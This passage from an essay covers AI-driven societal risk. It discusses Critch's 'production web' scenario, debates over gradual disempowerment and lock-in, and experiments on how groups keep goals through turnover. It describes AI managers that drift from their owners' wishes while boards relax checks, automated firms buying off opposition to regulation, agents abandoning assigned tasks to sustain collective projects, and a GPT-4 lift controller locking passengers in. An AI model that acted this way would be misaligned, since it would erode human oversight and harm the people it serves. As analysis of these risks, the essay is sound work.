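Critch's main example is a story about how humanity could die out without any single agent, human or AI, causing it. Software firms start selling an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and they form a self-sufficient network called the production web. They sell goods so cheaply that regulators, who judge companies by the welfare of consumers, have no grounds to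 act against them. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up instead of being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency transform the world economy in about a year. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure to produce. He describes this pressure as a control loop in which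 slow producers drop out and fast ones remain, regardless of which jobs are automated first.

He finds wars and economies relatively obvious examples of such processes. In his war story, two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation for any attack they detect. One false alarm starts the same war whether the detection system retaliates automatically or officers watch its screen under public orders to retaliate. Better detectors would make false alarms rarer, but both threats would remain.

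These stories can't count as evidence that such processes are robust, since they all end alike because Critch wrote them that way. The case has to rest on the argument behind them, which has roughly four steps:

1. In each role, such as making steel or lending money, actors that produce faster and more cheaply displace the others.
2. If one actor drops out or refuses to take part, a similar one takes over its role.
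3. Changing any one actor therefore doesn't change the outcome.
4. The outcome is bad for people, even if each actor serves its owners fairly well.

### Testing the argument

One reader who calls the essay one of the most important on its subject still doubts step 1. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a firm whose methods they dislike. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), made the related point that caring about people is only a slight handicap. Suppose that savers on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If all savings earn the same return, the share falls by a little under a third.

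Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny. He worried more about an early phase in which ruthless firms gain small advantages, none large enough to alarm a regulator, and more scrupulous rivals copy them to keep up. Christiano asked why the ruthless firms would be ahead to begin with, since people who care about others can invest too. Critch answered that groups with one simple aim coordinate more easily than groups with many. That may be true of a single firm, but Christiano pointed out that rival firms seeking profit would still charge one another as much as they could and keep their best methods to themselves.

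Step 2 depends on how many others could fill the role. If one bakery in a city closes, another will sell the bread, but if one of only two countries that can build a certain weapon gives it up, there may be no replacement. Another commenter argued that a few governments could stop the production web. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than two-fifths of the world's output, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries for much weaker reasons than the survival of humanity. This argument assumes that their AI advisers would warn them honestly. Critch was less confident in governments. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each loosen control over their technology until humanity died out.

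Step 3 follows if the first two hold, but only for changes to one actor at a time. It leaves open what would happen if somebody changed all the actors at once, or the rules under which they compete. In the 1840s Britain had a "gauge war" between railways with different widths of track. Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity* how Parliament settled it with a single Act in 1846. Critch would agree that changing the rules can help. He recommends giving agents better preferences, but also reducing competitive pressure and designing more cooperative ways for them to deal with one another.

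Step 4 drew the most determined objection. Christiano argued that if the AI managers of a firm in the production web are aligned with its shareholders, the firm can automate everything, trade at full speed and still use its earnings for the shareholders, who presumably want food and breathable air. Competition explains why firms produce a great deal, but not why none of the product reaches the owners. Christiano argued that this would happen only if the managers were misaligned, in which case the harm would come from faulty members.

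Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to check less often. It obeys, perhaps after warning that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board does the same while wishing that the others would stop. Each firm stays close enough to its owners' wishes that they let it continue, while the firms together do what none of the owners wanted. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But this result holds only if errors compound and nobody corrects them, and whether anyone would is the point in dispute.

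Christiano answered that an assistant that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a standard case of misalignment. He seems right on this narrower point. Competition leads to the disaster only if members also serve their owners imperfectly. But Critch has described how competition could give owners a reason to tolerate such members, and even to prefer them. The practical disagreement is about how much work it takes to check an AI manager. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a treaty or a regulator might keep the checks in place. If it takes as much effort as building the manager did, better alignment would help more.

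Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who advised Critch on the concept, emphasizes roles rather than competition. In his account, a process is agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than facts about particular agents do. One should then ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether the firms are likely to capture their regulator, before asking what any one firm will do. This makes it easier to check whether a process is agent-agnostic. Market structure mattered if the outcome changed after a court broke up a monopoly, whereas if the same monopoly behaved differently under a new owner, the particular agent mattered and the process was not agent-agnostic. Gilbert expects the most likely disasters to come from market failures that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

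### When a process becomes an agent

Companies and markets are both made of roles, so roles can't distinguish them. Two better tests for a robust group agent are whether it changes its means when something blocks it and whether it corrects departures from a single target.

The walkers in Critch's first example pass both tests. If roadworks block the usual street, they take another, and if they miss a turning, somebody notices and they go back. They are therefore a group agent for as long as the walk lasts. Like the strangers on the beach, though, they have no settled way of deciding what to do next.

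Competition between firms seems to pass the first test. If a government bans automated management, firms may automate engineering instead. But each firm switches for its own profit. Suppose, for example, that an enforceable treaty limited how fast anyone may automate, blocking all the firms at once. A group agent whose goal was automation would look for a way around the treaty and share the work among its members. Critch's boards would welcome the treaty, because each wants the others to slow down. A process isn't defending a goal if its participants would be glad to see it stopped, even though it can be very hard to stop from inside.

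Prices are a harder case for the second test. A shortage raises the price of wheat, which attracts more sellers until the price falls again. This correction gives some support to Jørgensen and colleagues, who include a market among their examples of collective agency. But the level to which the price returns changes with costs and tastes, so the market has no fixed target that a newcomer could learn or work against.

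Critch prefers not to call these processes agents because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who insist on the term, he suggests an informal definition under which the process must cut across its members' boundaries and tend to keep functioning when someone interferes with a member. The traffic jam arguably meets this definition, which is a good reason to want a stricter one.

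His fastest story also shows why the line matters. Towards its end, the automated organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. Three organisations that are covering the Earth with factories agree to divide it rather than fight. These participants are working together to protect what they are doing, and a treaty would no longer be enough to stop them. The process has become much closer to a group agent, but the story doesn't explain when this happened.

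Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, thinks that the mathematics for describing such changes is missing. He has called for a theory of "hierarchical agency", meaning agents made of agents, and compares the subject today with the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood a part of it. The theory he wants would describe a group and its members as the same type of mathematical object, so it couldn't treat workers as agents but their firm as a contract. It would also allow a group to believe things that its members don't, and to have goals about its members, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Such goals matter for turnover because a group that tries to shape its members is acting to keep its own goal in place, which a traffic jam doesn't do.

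Kulveit has set out requirements rather than a theory. One reader responded with a small model of when a group has a purpose of its own. Two players each toss a coin to choose between two moves. This can be the best choice for each player if both believe that the other would exploit anything predictable. But if one agent controlled both choices, no goal could make the two tosses better than every fixed pair of moves, because the average result across the pairs is never higher than the result of the best pair. In this model, each player acts with a purpose but the pair does not. If the players choose fixed moves instead, the pair can have a purpose too.

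### Collectives that work to keep themselves going

Sunehag suggests how a collection of agents could acquire goals that nobody gave it. He argues that organising a task can take far more work than doing it. Suppose ten workers have to discover who should do which of ten jobs, and can test only complete arrangements. Each job might take only a minute once the right person has it, but there are 3,628,800 possible arrangements. Workers who find one that works well have good reason to keep it, so they write notes and assign roles. Later members inherit these, along with commitments that were never part of their assigned tasks, which can come to include keeping the collective going.

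In Sunehag's example, from the summer of 2026, AI agents continued collective projects across hundreds of separate runs, with later agents leaving their assigned tasks to join in.

His theorems don't prove that upkeep turns into a goal. Much upkeep serves the task, as when a hospital employs accountants because it could not treat patients for long without them. Signs that upkeep has become a goal are that it continues after it has stopped helping with the task, or that the organisation chooses a task to keep itself busy. Michels thought he saw this in party officials who had a living to protect. AI agents needn't have one, so if they behave in the same way, the cause must be different. One plausible cause is Sunehag's, that an agent that reads the shared notes may treat the group's projects as part of its job.

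He recommends training agents to leave agreements and priorities to their human users, and to check with those users whenever another agent asks for something outside the approved task. He also thinks that a lead agent directed by a person can often organise the work with less effort than independent agents can, because it doesn't have to find partners and negotiate roles, although supervising and checking the workers also take effort. He most wants to avoid a society of agents that takes charge of its own coordination and spends more and more of its work on sustaining itself.

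### Institutions without their people

Sunehag is concerned with new collectives of AI agents, but similar questions arise when old institutions replace their human members with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. The paper gives more weight to the second reason, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

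In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms therefore have to pay people and make what people want. A state needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. A government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to respond to its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put many governments in that position. If AI does the work, provides the tax revenue (through its owners' profits) and replaces soldiers and police, the state can stop serving its citizens while keeping its name, flag and elections.

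When one clerk succeeds another, the newcomer also needs food, housing and a tolerable government, without any charter having to say so. If those shared needs helped to keep the institution's goal in place, a replacement that lacks them could weaken the goal even while performing every written duty perfectly. This would be goal displacement through turnover, of a kind that ordinary turnover doesn't prepare anyone for.

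As in Critch's stories, competition drives the replacement, because companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that the systems can't be relied on to correct one another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, for example, it repairs the economic loss but leaves citizens dependent for their living on a state that no longer needs them.

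*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, accepts much of this but disputes who would lose. It points out that although wages may disappear, people would still own the capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If the systems are aligned, the likely result is a small group of very powerful owners and officials, which is still bad but doesn't disempower everyone. That group might be only dozens of people in a few countries and companies. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where their choices were leading. The essay guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also makes the best case it can for the opposing view, with some twenty leading AI companies and a public that prefers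 flattering systems to truthful ones, which turns out more convincing than expected.

Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. A comment on the reply, *Also very rough response*, argues that the danger remains if the word means only that a system does what its developer wants and approves. The danger goes away if an aligned system is one that carries out what humanity would want on reflection, but only because that definition assumes the problem is already solved.

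Another defender of the paper illustrated the argument about competition with an imagined contest. Two teams of people and AI compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that the people must stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people are no longer in charge. An opponent asked why only one team should survive, and the result depends on that assumption. If the weaker team only ends up somewhat poorer, like Christiano's cautious investor, its people can accept the loss and keep control.

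Jedlička argues that the paper counts feedback that speeds the process up but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, political movements and differences between countries. The Writers Guild of America, for instance, has already used collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. His criticism is fair for any forecast in which the whole world changes at one pace. His historical examples are the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and expect AI surveillance and policing to make it harder.

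The people at the top could give different orders and would not need to revolt. Perhaps the deepest disagreement is over whether they would. The reply depends on a president or chief executive changing course after learning that the institution was about to strip its own leaders of power. A defender of the paper doubts that leaders direct their institutions so freely even now. Leaders receive money and status, and in return they do what keeps the state strong or the company growing, usually in the sincere belief that it is right. Michels's party officials are some evidence for this view. But those officials kept their posts by being cautious, whereas a chief executive who saw that the next round of automation would remove the last human decision from the company would have a personal reason to stop it.

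## Where a group's goal is kept and how newcomers take it on

A newcomer to an institution arrives with ordinary human needs but has to learn what the institution is for. A volunteer lifeboat station, for example, exists to help anyone in trouble at sea, whether or not they can pay. A recruit can learn this in several ways. The oldest crew member remembers the founders and tells stories about them. The crew launch as soon as a call comes in, and the recruit copies them. The handbook has a rule about launching, and the alarm keeps ringing until the boat is in the water or an officer has entered a reason for staying ashore. A board on the boathouse wall lists everyone earlier crews saved, including fishermen and smugglers.

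Each of these holds at least part of the station's goal, and each can be destroyed, so that the recruit learns nothing from it, or corrupted, so that the recruit learns the wrong thing. Corruption is often worse, because a crew that loses its handbook will look for another but will follow one that has been altered.

| Where the goal is held | What destroys it | What corrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Members' memories | Death, departure or, for an AI agent, a reset | Forgetting, and stories that improve in the retelling |
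| Habits passed on by example | A gap that leaves newcomers with nobody to copy | Small departures that newcomers keep making in the same direction |
| Written rules and records | Fire, deletion or a staff that never reads them | Amendments, entries without their history, new readings of old words |
| Rules enforced by the working environment | Someone switches off the check, or the work moves elsewhere | A check on the wrong thing, or someone who rewrites it |
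| Traces in shared surroundings | Weather, demolition, tidying up | Wrong guesses about why earlier members left things as they did |

Memories and habits can pass only between people who overlap. If the whole crew resigns on Friday and a new one starts on Monday, both are lost, but a handbook can still be useful forty years later. Unlike a handbook, an old crew member can explain what the founders would have thought of a case that nobody foresaw. Keeping copies of the goal in several places helps if somebody compares them and repairs the damaged one, as Sunehag's system did with its stored word. Otherwise, the copies may come to differ. If the handbook requires the crew to launch for anyone but they launch only for local boats, a recruit will probably do as the crew do.

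### Traditions planted in the laboratory

A small, still light in a dark room seems to move, an illusion called the autokinetic effect. Since the light isn't really moving, viewers can check their estimates of how far it moves only against one another's, and they readily adopt the estimates they hear.

Jacobs and Campbell used the illusion in 1961 to plant a false tradition and see how long it would last. MacNeil and Sherif describe the design in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976). In two control conditions, people judged the light alone or in threes. In the other four, groups of two to four people began with one to three confederates, who posed as ordinary participants and gave exaggerated estimates. After each round of judgments, which the experimenters called a generation, one confederate left and a newcomer joined. Once all the confederates had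 left, the longest-serving participants left in turn, so newcomers were soon learning from people who had been newcomers too.

In the strongest condition, three confederates joined one real participant and said that a light had moved 15 to 16 inches. Without confederates, people estimated about 4 inches. The confederates were all gone by the fourth generation. The exaggeration persisted for several generations after they left, but in every experimental condition the estimates fell sharply towards the natural figure. The number of confederates made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that the strongest conditions might preserve the exaggeration undiminished.

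They explained the decline by noting that each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people he or she learned from. Suppose the planted figure is 15 inches, the natural figure is 4, and each newcomer learns from the one before and keeps 90% of the excess over 4. The first newcomer says 13.9 inches, the seventh about 9.3 and the twentieth about 5.3. Each newcomer learns fairly accurately, but the errors add up because they are all in the same direction. If newcomers erred upwards as often as downwards, individual groups would wander, but the average across many groups would stay at 15.

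According to *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014), Jacobs and Campbell concluded that any belief that lasts must have some value of its own, because social influence alone can't sustain it against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction".

MacNeil and Sherif thought the planted norm had been too hard to believe. It allowed a spread of only one inch, while people's natural estimates spread over about seven inches. They repeated the experiment with two planted norms, each as wide as the natural one: a moderate norm of 9 to 15 inches and an extreme norm of 15 to 21. Groups of four schoolboys made 30 judgments each in every generation. Three confederates left one by one, and the groups then continued for eight generations without them.

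| Generation without confederates | Estimates still within 9–15 inches | Median (inches) | Estimates still within 15–21 inches | Median (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 | 63% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 10.5 | 28% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 74% | 10.2 | 18% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 9.5 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 65% | 10.0 | 2% | 7.5 |
| 6 | 37% | 8.2 | 1% | 6.5 |
| 7 | 37% | 8.1 | 1% | 7.0 |
| 8 | 27% | 7.5 | 2% | 6.0 |

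Over the eight generations, conformity to the moderate norm fell each time by about 16% of what remained, so it halved every four generations. Conformity to the extreme norm fell by more than half per generation on average, until almost none remained in the fifth. These rates are rough because the researchers ran only two groups for each norm. In the groups without a planted norm, the median stayed between 4 and 6 inches throughout.

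The extreme norm looked secure while the confederates were there. In the first two generations, more than 90% of newcomers' estimates fell within it. Two generations after the last confederate left, only 23% did. A founder who watches people only while they work alongside the founders could therefore badly overestimate how well a goal has taken hold.

Weick and Gilfillan (1971) tried the same thing with a task that people could get right or wrong. Three men each chose a number from 0 to 10 without talking, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would have worked. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced one member at a time for 11 generations. By the fourth generation, the groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one. The groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although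 other procedures were just as easy.

A habit can therefore be arbitrary and still survive turnover if nothing pulls members away from it. The complicated procedures disappeared even though the experimenters told every newcomer what the group's procedure was. At the lifeboat station, the crew would probably stop launching in a gale for a stranger before it stopped keeping the boat painted. If members always find the same part of a group's goal hard, the group will tend to lose that part first, and may not notice because the rest of the work goes on as usual.

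Caldwell and Eve found that warning people their work would be tested slows this down. Participants built towers from raw spaghetti and modelling clay, and earned more for taller ones. They worked in chains of five. Each saw only photographs of the last two towers in the chain, so they could learn from the towers but not from watching or talking to the builders. The first person in the chain saw two towers that an experimenter had built, with either a square base or three legs. In half the chains, participants also heard that their tower would have to survive a series of structural tests before anyone measured it, but the experimenter only sat beside it for five minutes.

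Telling builders about the invented tests made them copy more. The last three builders in each chain had never seen the original tower, but in the chains that heard the story about tests, their towers still shared 2.5 out of 4 features with the original if it was square-based and 1.9 if it was three-legged. In the other chains the figures were 1.1 and 1.4, and the towers resembled the chain's own original no more than the rival design. These results leave out two chains whose members probably didn't believe the story, but including them didn't change which results were significant. The square-based towers were clearly shorter, so uncertainty led people to preserve a worse design as well as a better one.

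When a goal's results are slow or hard to measure, members have more reason to copy their predecessors and less chance of noticing that they have copied a mistake. Members of a group that works for the welfare of people a century from now, for example, can't easily find out whether an easier approach would do as well. Members can also learn the wrong lesson from the results they do see. Levitt and March (1988) observe that organisations change their routines according to how their members interpret the past, especially how they judge results against targets. If a hospital's target is the number of patients discharged, its staff can learn from experience to discharge people too early.

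Applying the decay rates themselves to real institutions would be a stretch. MacNeil and Sherif point out that their schoolboys had nothing at stake, whereas people's political and religious attitudes can persist for generations after they have stopped fitting the circumstances. They also give two examples of arbitrary customs, one that faded quickly and one that has lasted. Before the Second World War, American soldiers addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). A year into the war, after a large intake of civilian recruits, only a few old-timers still did. English spelling, which Norman-French scribes made needlessly awkward, has survived for centuries. It must have lasted partly because any writer can look up a word in a dictionary, whereas the recruits had only the old-timers to copy.

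### Rules that outlast the team that wrote them

Written rules let newcomers learn from people they never met. *Relic*, the system for teams of AI agents in which experimenters could replace members, goes further by building the rules into the software the members work with. It addresses a common programming problem in which one agent changes an interface, the part of a program that other parts use to interact with it, and another agent keeps writing code for the old version. They can agree to review such changes in future, but if the second agent leaves, its replacement won't know about the agreement.

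In *Relic*, members who keep having the same problem can propose a rule. The proposal must specify what triggers the rule, which role is responsible, what evidence that role must supply and what happens if it doesn't. A rule normally needs two supporters, two approvers and a short waiting period before the team adopts it, although the software can supply missing approvals if a proposal is stuck for long enough. The software then attaches the rule to the actions it covers. In one run of 336 steps, an agent proposed an interface-review rule at step 12. The team adopted it at step 21 and amended it twice. The software enforced it 211 times across 12 proposed code changes, 11 of which the team eventually accepted.

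The main study covered 360 runs with three AI models and ten software projects. It measured the share of requirements that the finished program fully met. Structured teams that couldn't make such rules averaged 14.06%, and teams that could averaged 19.76%.

A further experiment tested what newcomers gain from rules they had no part in making. The researchers took rules that teams had repeatedly arrived at and condensed them into six, which they fixed before the test. For example, nobody may merge a change into the main program without an independent review, and nobody may rerun a failed test without changing something first. New eight-member teams with empty memories then worked on the ten projects, three times each. Some teams received the rules only as text. Others received the same text, and the software also enforced the rules.

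Teams without any inherited rules passed 25.4% of the tests of what their programs did. Teams that inherited only the text of the rules passed 34.6%, and teams that inherited both the text and its enforcement passed 41.2%. Reading the rules therefore accounts for 9.2 points of the gain and enforcement for another 6.5 (the figures are rounded). The 95% interval for the benefit of enforcement runs from 0.7 to 15.6 points, so it may be slight or considerable. The comparison with no rules is less well controlled than the one between text and enforcement, because the researchers took the results for teams without rules from the main study instead of running new ones. A separate set of 30 runs with another model also supports the value of enforcement. When teams could make and read rules but the software didn't enforce them, the share of requirements met in full fell from 22.20% to 15.03%.

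All six are working rules, and none of them determines what the software is for. The experimenters gave every team its final goal as the project's requirements, so no team had to keep that goal in place or pass it on. The rules were also frozen, and each new team used them for a single project, so the experiment can't show whether the rules would have drifted over a dozen generations of teams, as the procedures did in Weick and Gilfillan's groups.

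To make the package enforceable, the researchers had to remove or rewrite every clause that the software couldn't check. Any group that builds its goal into its equipment will face the same restriction. The lifeboat station's alarm can register that the boat has left, but not whether the crew searched properly. If the crew come to judge what matters by the alarm, they will keep the part of the goal that it can register and may lose the rest.

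*Where Reliability Lives* followed a simulated settlement of agents with a central ledger, whose software checks every attempted act against the actual state of the simulated world. In one test, the agents received false information from a source they trusted. They wasted about 900 actions per run on useless attempts, but the software blocked all 5,455 of these attempts, and none of the false beliefs got into the shared record. However, the designers had put the checks out of the agents' reach, and the experiment did not include a capable agent trying to get around them.

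Another test in the same world shows that a record can mislead even when every entry is true. Saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, and when a face collapsed, a tribunal had to decide why. It did not look closely for tool marks if the face had a reputation for being unsafe. In one version, a warning sign recorded that a face was unsafe but not that it had seemed sound until the night before. The tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 cases of sabotage. When the record also kept the earlier reading, the number fell to 4. Offices often lose this kind of information when someone updates a rule and deletes the old one, so their successors can't tell that anything changed.

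### Copying without errors

If a group could copy its goal perfectly, turnover wouldn't change the goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, would make nearly perfect copying possible. Formation Research, a group that studies the risk of undesirable lock-in, breaks the argument into three parts. AGI would make it possible to store complex values digitally. Error correction would keep the stored data accurate. Copies in many places would protect the data from local disasters.

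The part about error correction is sound, and the method can be very powerful. Suppose that each bit of a file has a probability p of flipping in a year, and that the keepers compare their copies every year and restore each bit to the majority value. With three copies, a bit is permanently wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3p². With seven copies, at least four have to flip, and the probability is about 35p⁴. If p is one in a million and the file is a trillion bits long, three copies will leave about three wrong bits a year, while seven will leave about one in nearly 30 billion years.

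This works because the errors are independent and the majority is usually right. In the autokinetic experiments, newcomers all erred in the same direction, so a vote among them would only have confirmed the drift. They also had no copy of the original to consult.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could use copies of an AGI to preserve a constitution. The power would train the AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or make their machines obey the constitution directly. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places. The AIs doing the daily work would learn and change, so the power would occasionally reload the original to check that they were still faithful to the constitution.

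The essay also explains how newcomers might stop being a source of change. Most new members of such a society would probably be AI systems, and their builders could choose their goals. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The regime would never have had to persuade a new generation, because its new members would already have shared Stalin's goals.

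Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, so a locked-in society could still change from day to day. In the terms used for the army at the river crossing, they argue that the institution would be robust to every kind of turnover and to accidental damage short of a worldwide catastrophe, but not necessarily to a determined and capable opponent. The economist Robin Hanson adds a time limit. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he expects even a power that ruled the whole Earth to face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

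### The same words, read differently

Even when a rule is copied perfectly, later members still have to decide what it requires. The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that states could execute people for murders they had committed at sixteen or seventeen. In 2005 it held that they could not. Four of the nine justices had changed in the meantime, but turnover doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Anthony Kennedy was in the majority both times. Lawyers disagree about whether the court drifted from the rule. Some believe that the words refer to whatever decent people now find cruel, in which case the court kept to the rule and applied it to changed opinions. Others believe that the words mean what they meant in 1791.

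AI systems that follow written principles have this problem too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put the language model GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger mentioned that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. After hearing that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might now do more harm, although its instructions had not changed.

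This matters for how newcomers take on a goal, because some AI developers use written principles to train new models. In the original version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, one copy of a model criticises another's answers using a principle picked at random, and the developers train the next model on the corrected answers. He et al. point out that this procedure doesn't check whether the principle applies to the case, or whether a different reading would be just as reasonable. If the critic takes "harm" to mean only physical injury, the new model will learn that reading, much as a recruit learns the handbook as the crew understand it.

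Legal systems limit such differences in several ways. Judges follow precedent, meaning earlier rulings on similar cases, and use standard maxims to read unclear passages. Higher courts can overrule lower ones, and legislatures and government agencies can rewrite a rule that keeps causing trouble. Lawmakers also leave records of what they were trying to do. In the training of AI models, He and colleagues found few counterparts to these methods, and they tested two. The first was rewriting ambiguous rules until different interpreters agreed more often on what complied. The second was giving interpreters explicit instructions on how to read the rules. Both methods reduced disagreement on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

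A panel can still agree on a reading that the drafters would have hated, and a group whose members all misread the charter in the same way will be a coherent agent with a different goal. The study also compared interpreters at one time rather than following a rule through successive generations of them. Precedent may even pass drift from one ruling to the next. A judge who follows the latest ruling is in much the same position as a newcomer who listens to the last newcomer's estimate. If every case presses in the same direction, a long series of small, defensible steps can take a court far from where it began. Unlike the people in the dark room, however, judges can reread the original text.

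Defenders of the lock-in argument have a good answer to part of this problem, which is to store the interpreter along with the words. The thousandth generation could then consult the same mind as the first, which would remove one large source of drift. Forethought compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the Constitution means. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed about what it meant. In 1791, two years after the Constitution took effect, Madison told Congress that it had no power to charter a national bank, and Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. In 1816, Madison himself signed the charter of a second national bank.

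A single stored AGI would have no co-authors to disagree with, and it could be made to return the same answer whenever it was given exactly the same input. But the input would change. After a thousand years, someone would have to explain many unfamiliar things to the AGI before asking whether the constitution allowed them, and whoever wrote the explanation could strongly influence the answer. The AGI could avoid this dependence by studying the new world itself. But if its values aren't cleanly separate from the rest of what it knows, and in a neural network they may well not be, learning could change them. An older copy could check for such changes, but it would understand less and less of the newer copy as that copy kept learning.

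This objection doesn't refute the argument. An institution that consulted a stored interpreter might still drift much more slowly than any court, and the people living under it might find little comfort in its goal lasting fifty thousand years rather than forever. But it has to be shown both that the data can survive and that the interpreter's judgments would stay faithful in situations nobody foresaw, and there is no calculation for the second like the one for seven copies.

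Much of the work since 2022 concerns what would follow if the argument is right. Forethought's essay describes other ways the future could become fixed, including rulers who never die and people who edit their own minds so that they can't lose their faith. Formation Research accepts the claim about error correction and notes that nobody had explicitly worked on it since the original paper. It looks for ways to make bad lock-ins less stable, such as adding random noise to a ruling AI's network, restarting the AI regularly or designing it to wear out. It acknowledges that noise would probably make the AI worse at everything else too. It also considers a group of both people and digital members, in which the people would introduce some of their own errors into whatever the digital members had preserved.

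## How much replacement and failure a group can absorb

A lifeboat station can preserve its purpose in its records, habits and equipment but still be unable to launch if half the crew leaves in the same month. Another station may lose more people over ten years and still answer every call.

### The pace of replacement

Sunehag has calculated how many trials a group may need to fill roles after losing several members at once. Suppose ten workers have to fill ten roles, each worker suits exactly one role, and nobody knows who suits what. Trying a worker in a role reliably shows whether that worker suits it. The group may have to try nine workers in the first role before it can infer that the tenth suits it. It may then need eight trials for the second role, seven for the third and so on, for a total of 45. For n workers, the total is n(n − 1)/2.

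No sequence of trials can guarantee fewer than 45. Unless a trial has shown that one worker, Ann, can't do another worker Ben's job, or that Ben can't do Ann's, the two could swap jobs without contradicting anything the group has learned. A successful trial would also settle the matter, but in the worst case trials succeed only when the group could already have worked out the result. The group then needs a separate trial for each pair of workers, and ten workers form 45 pairs.

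Suppose that four of the ten leave together, and four newcomers arrive who suit the vacant roles in some unknown order. If the group remembers who does the other six jobs, it needs at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 further trials. For k replacements at once, the maximum is k(k − 1)/2. But if the four leave one at a time, and the group fills each vacancy before the next departure, it needs no trials, because each newcomer must suit the only vacant role. Replacing all ten at once takes up to 45 trials, as many as a new group would need, while replacing them in two batches of five takes up to 20.

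These numbers depend on optimistic assumptions. Sunehag counts only trials and the workers' own actions, so teaching, record-keeping and deduction add nothing to the total. Sunehag also assumes that every newcomer suits some vacancy. No employer can rely on that, and without it even one departure could start a long search. In other ways the result is too pessimistic, because it describes the worst case. A lucky group could place four newcomers in three trials, and most recruits apply for a particular post, so their employer already has a good idea of where they belong. The calculation is most useful for emergencies in which people have to take over whatever jobs are vacant. There, the worst-case number of trials grows roughly with the square of the number of people who left together.

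Roles also have to last long enough to save more work than it takes to set them up. In another of Sunehag's examples, two identical programs each receive a 0 or a 1 and have to report whether the digits differ. Without roles, both programs send their digit, work out the answer and report it, which takes 18 operations. If one always sends and the other always reports, the task takes 13. The programs can settle on roles by making random proposals until they propose different ones, but on average this reduces the total work only if they then share at least seven tasks. If turnover wiped out the roles every five tasks, the pair would do better without them.

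Some groups avoid the matching problem by not having fixed roles. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot swarm whose operator draws the most important areas on a map and sends it to the whole swarm. Each robot then divides its time between areas according to their importance, allowing for the time other robots have already spent there. Some earlier systems gave each robot a territory and had to redraw the boundaries when one broke down. This swarm needs no reassignment, and the operator can use the same drawing for five robots or for fifty, the largest number simulated. Losing robots slows the search but doesn't change its priorities. This works because the robots are interchangeable, unlike a surgeon and an anaesthetist.

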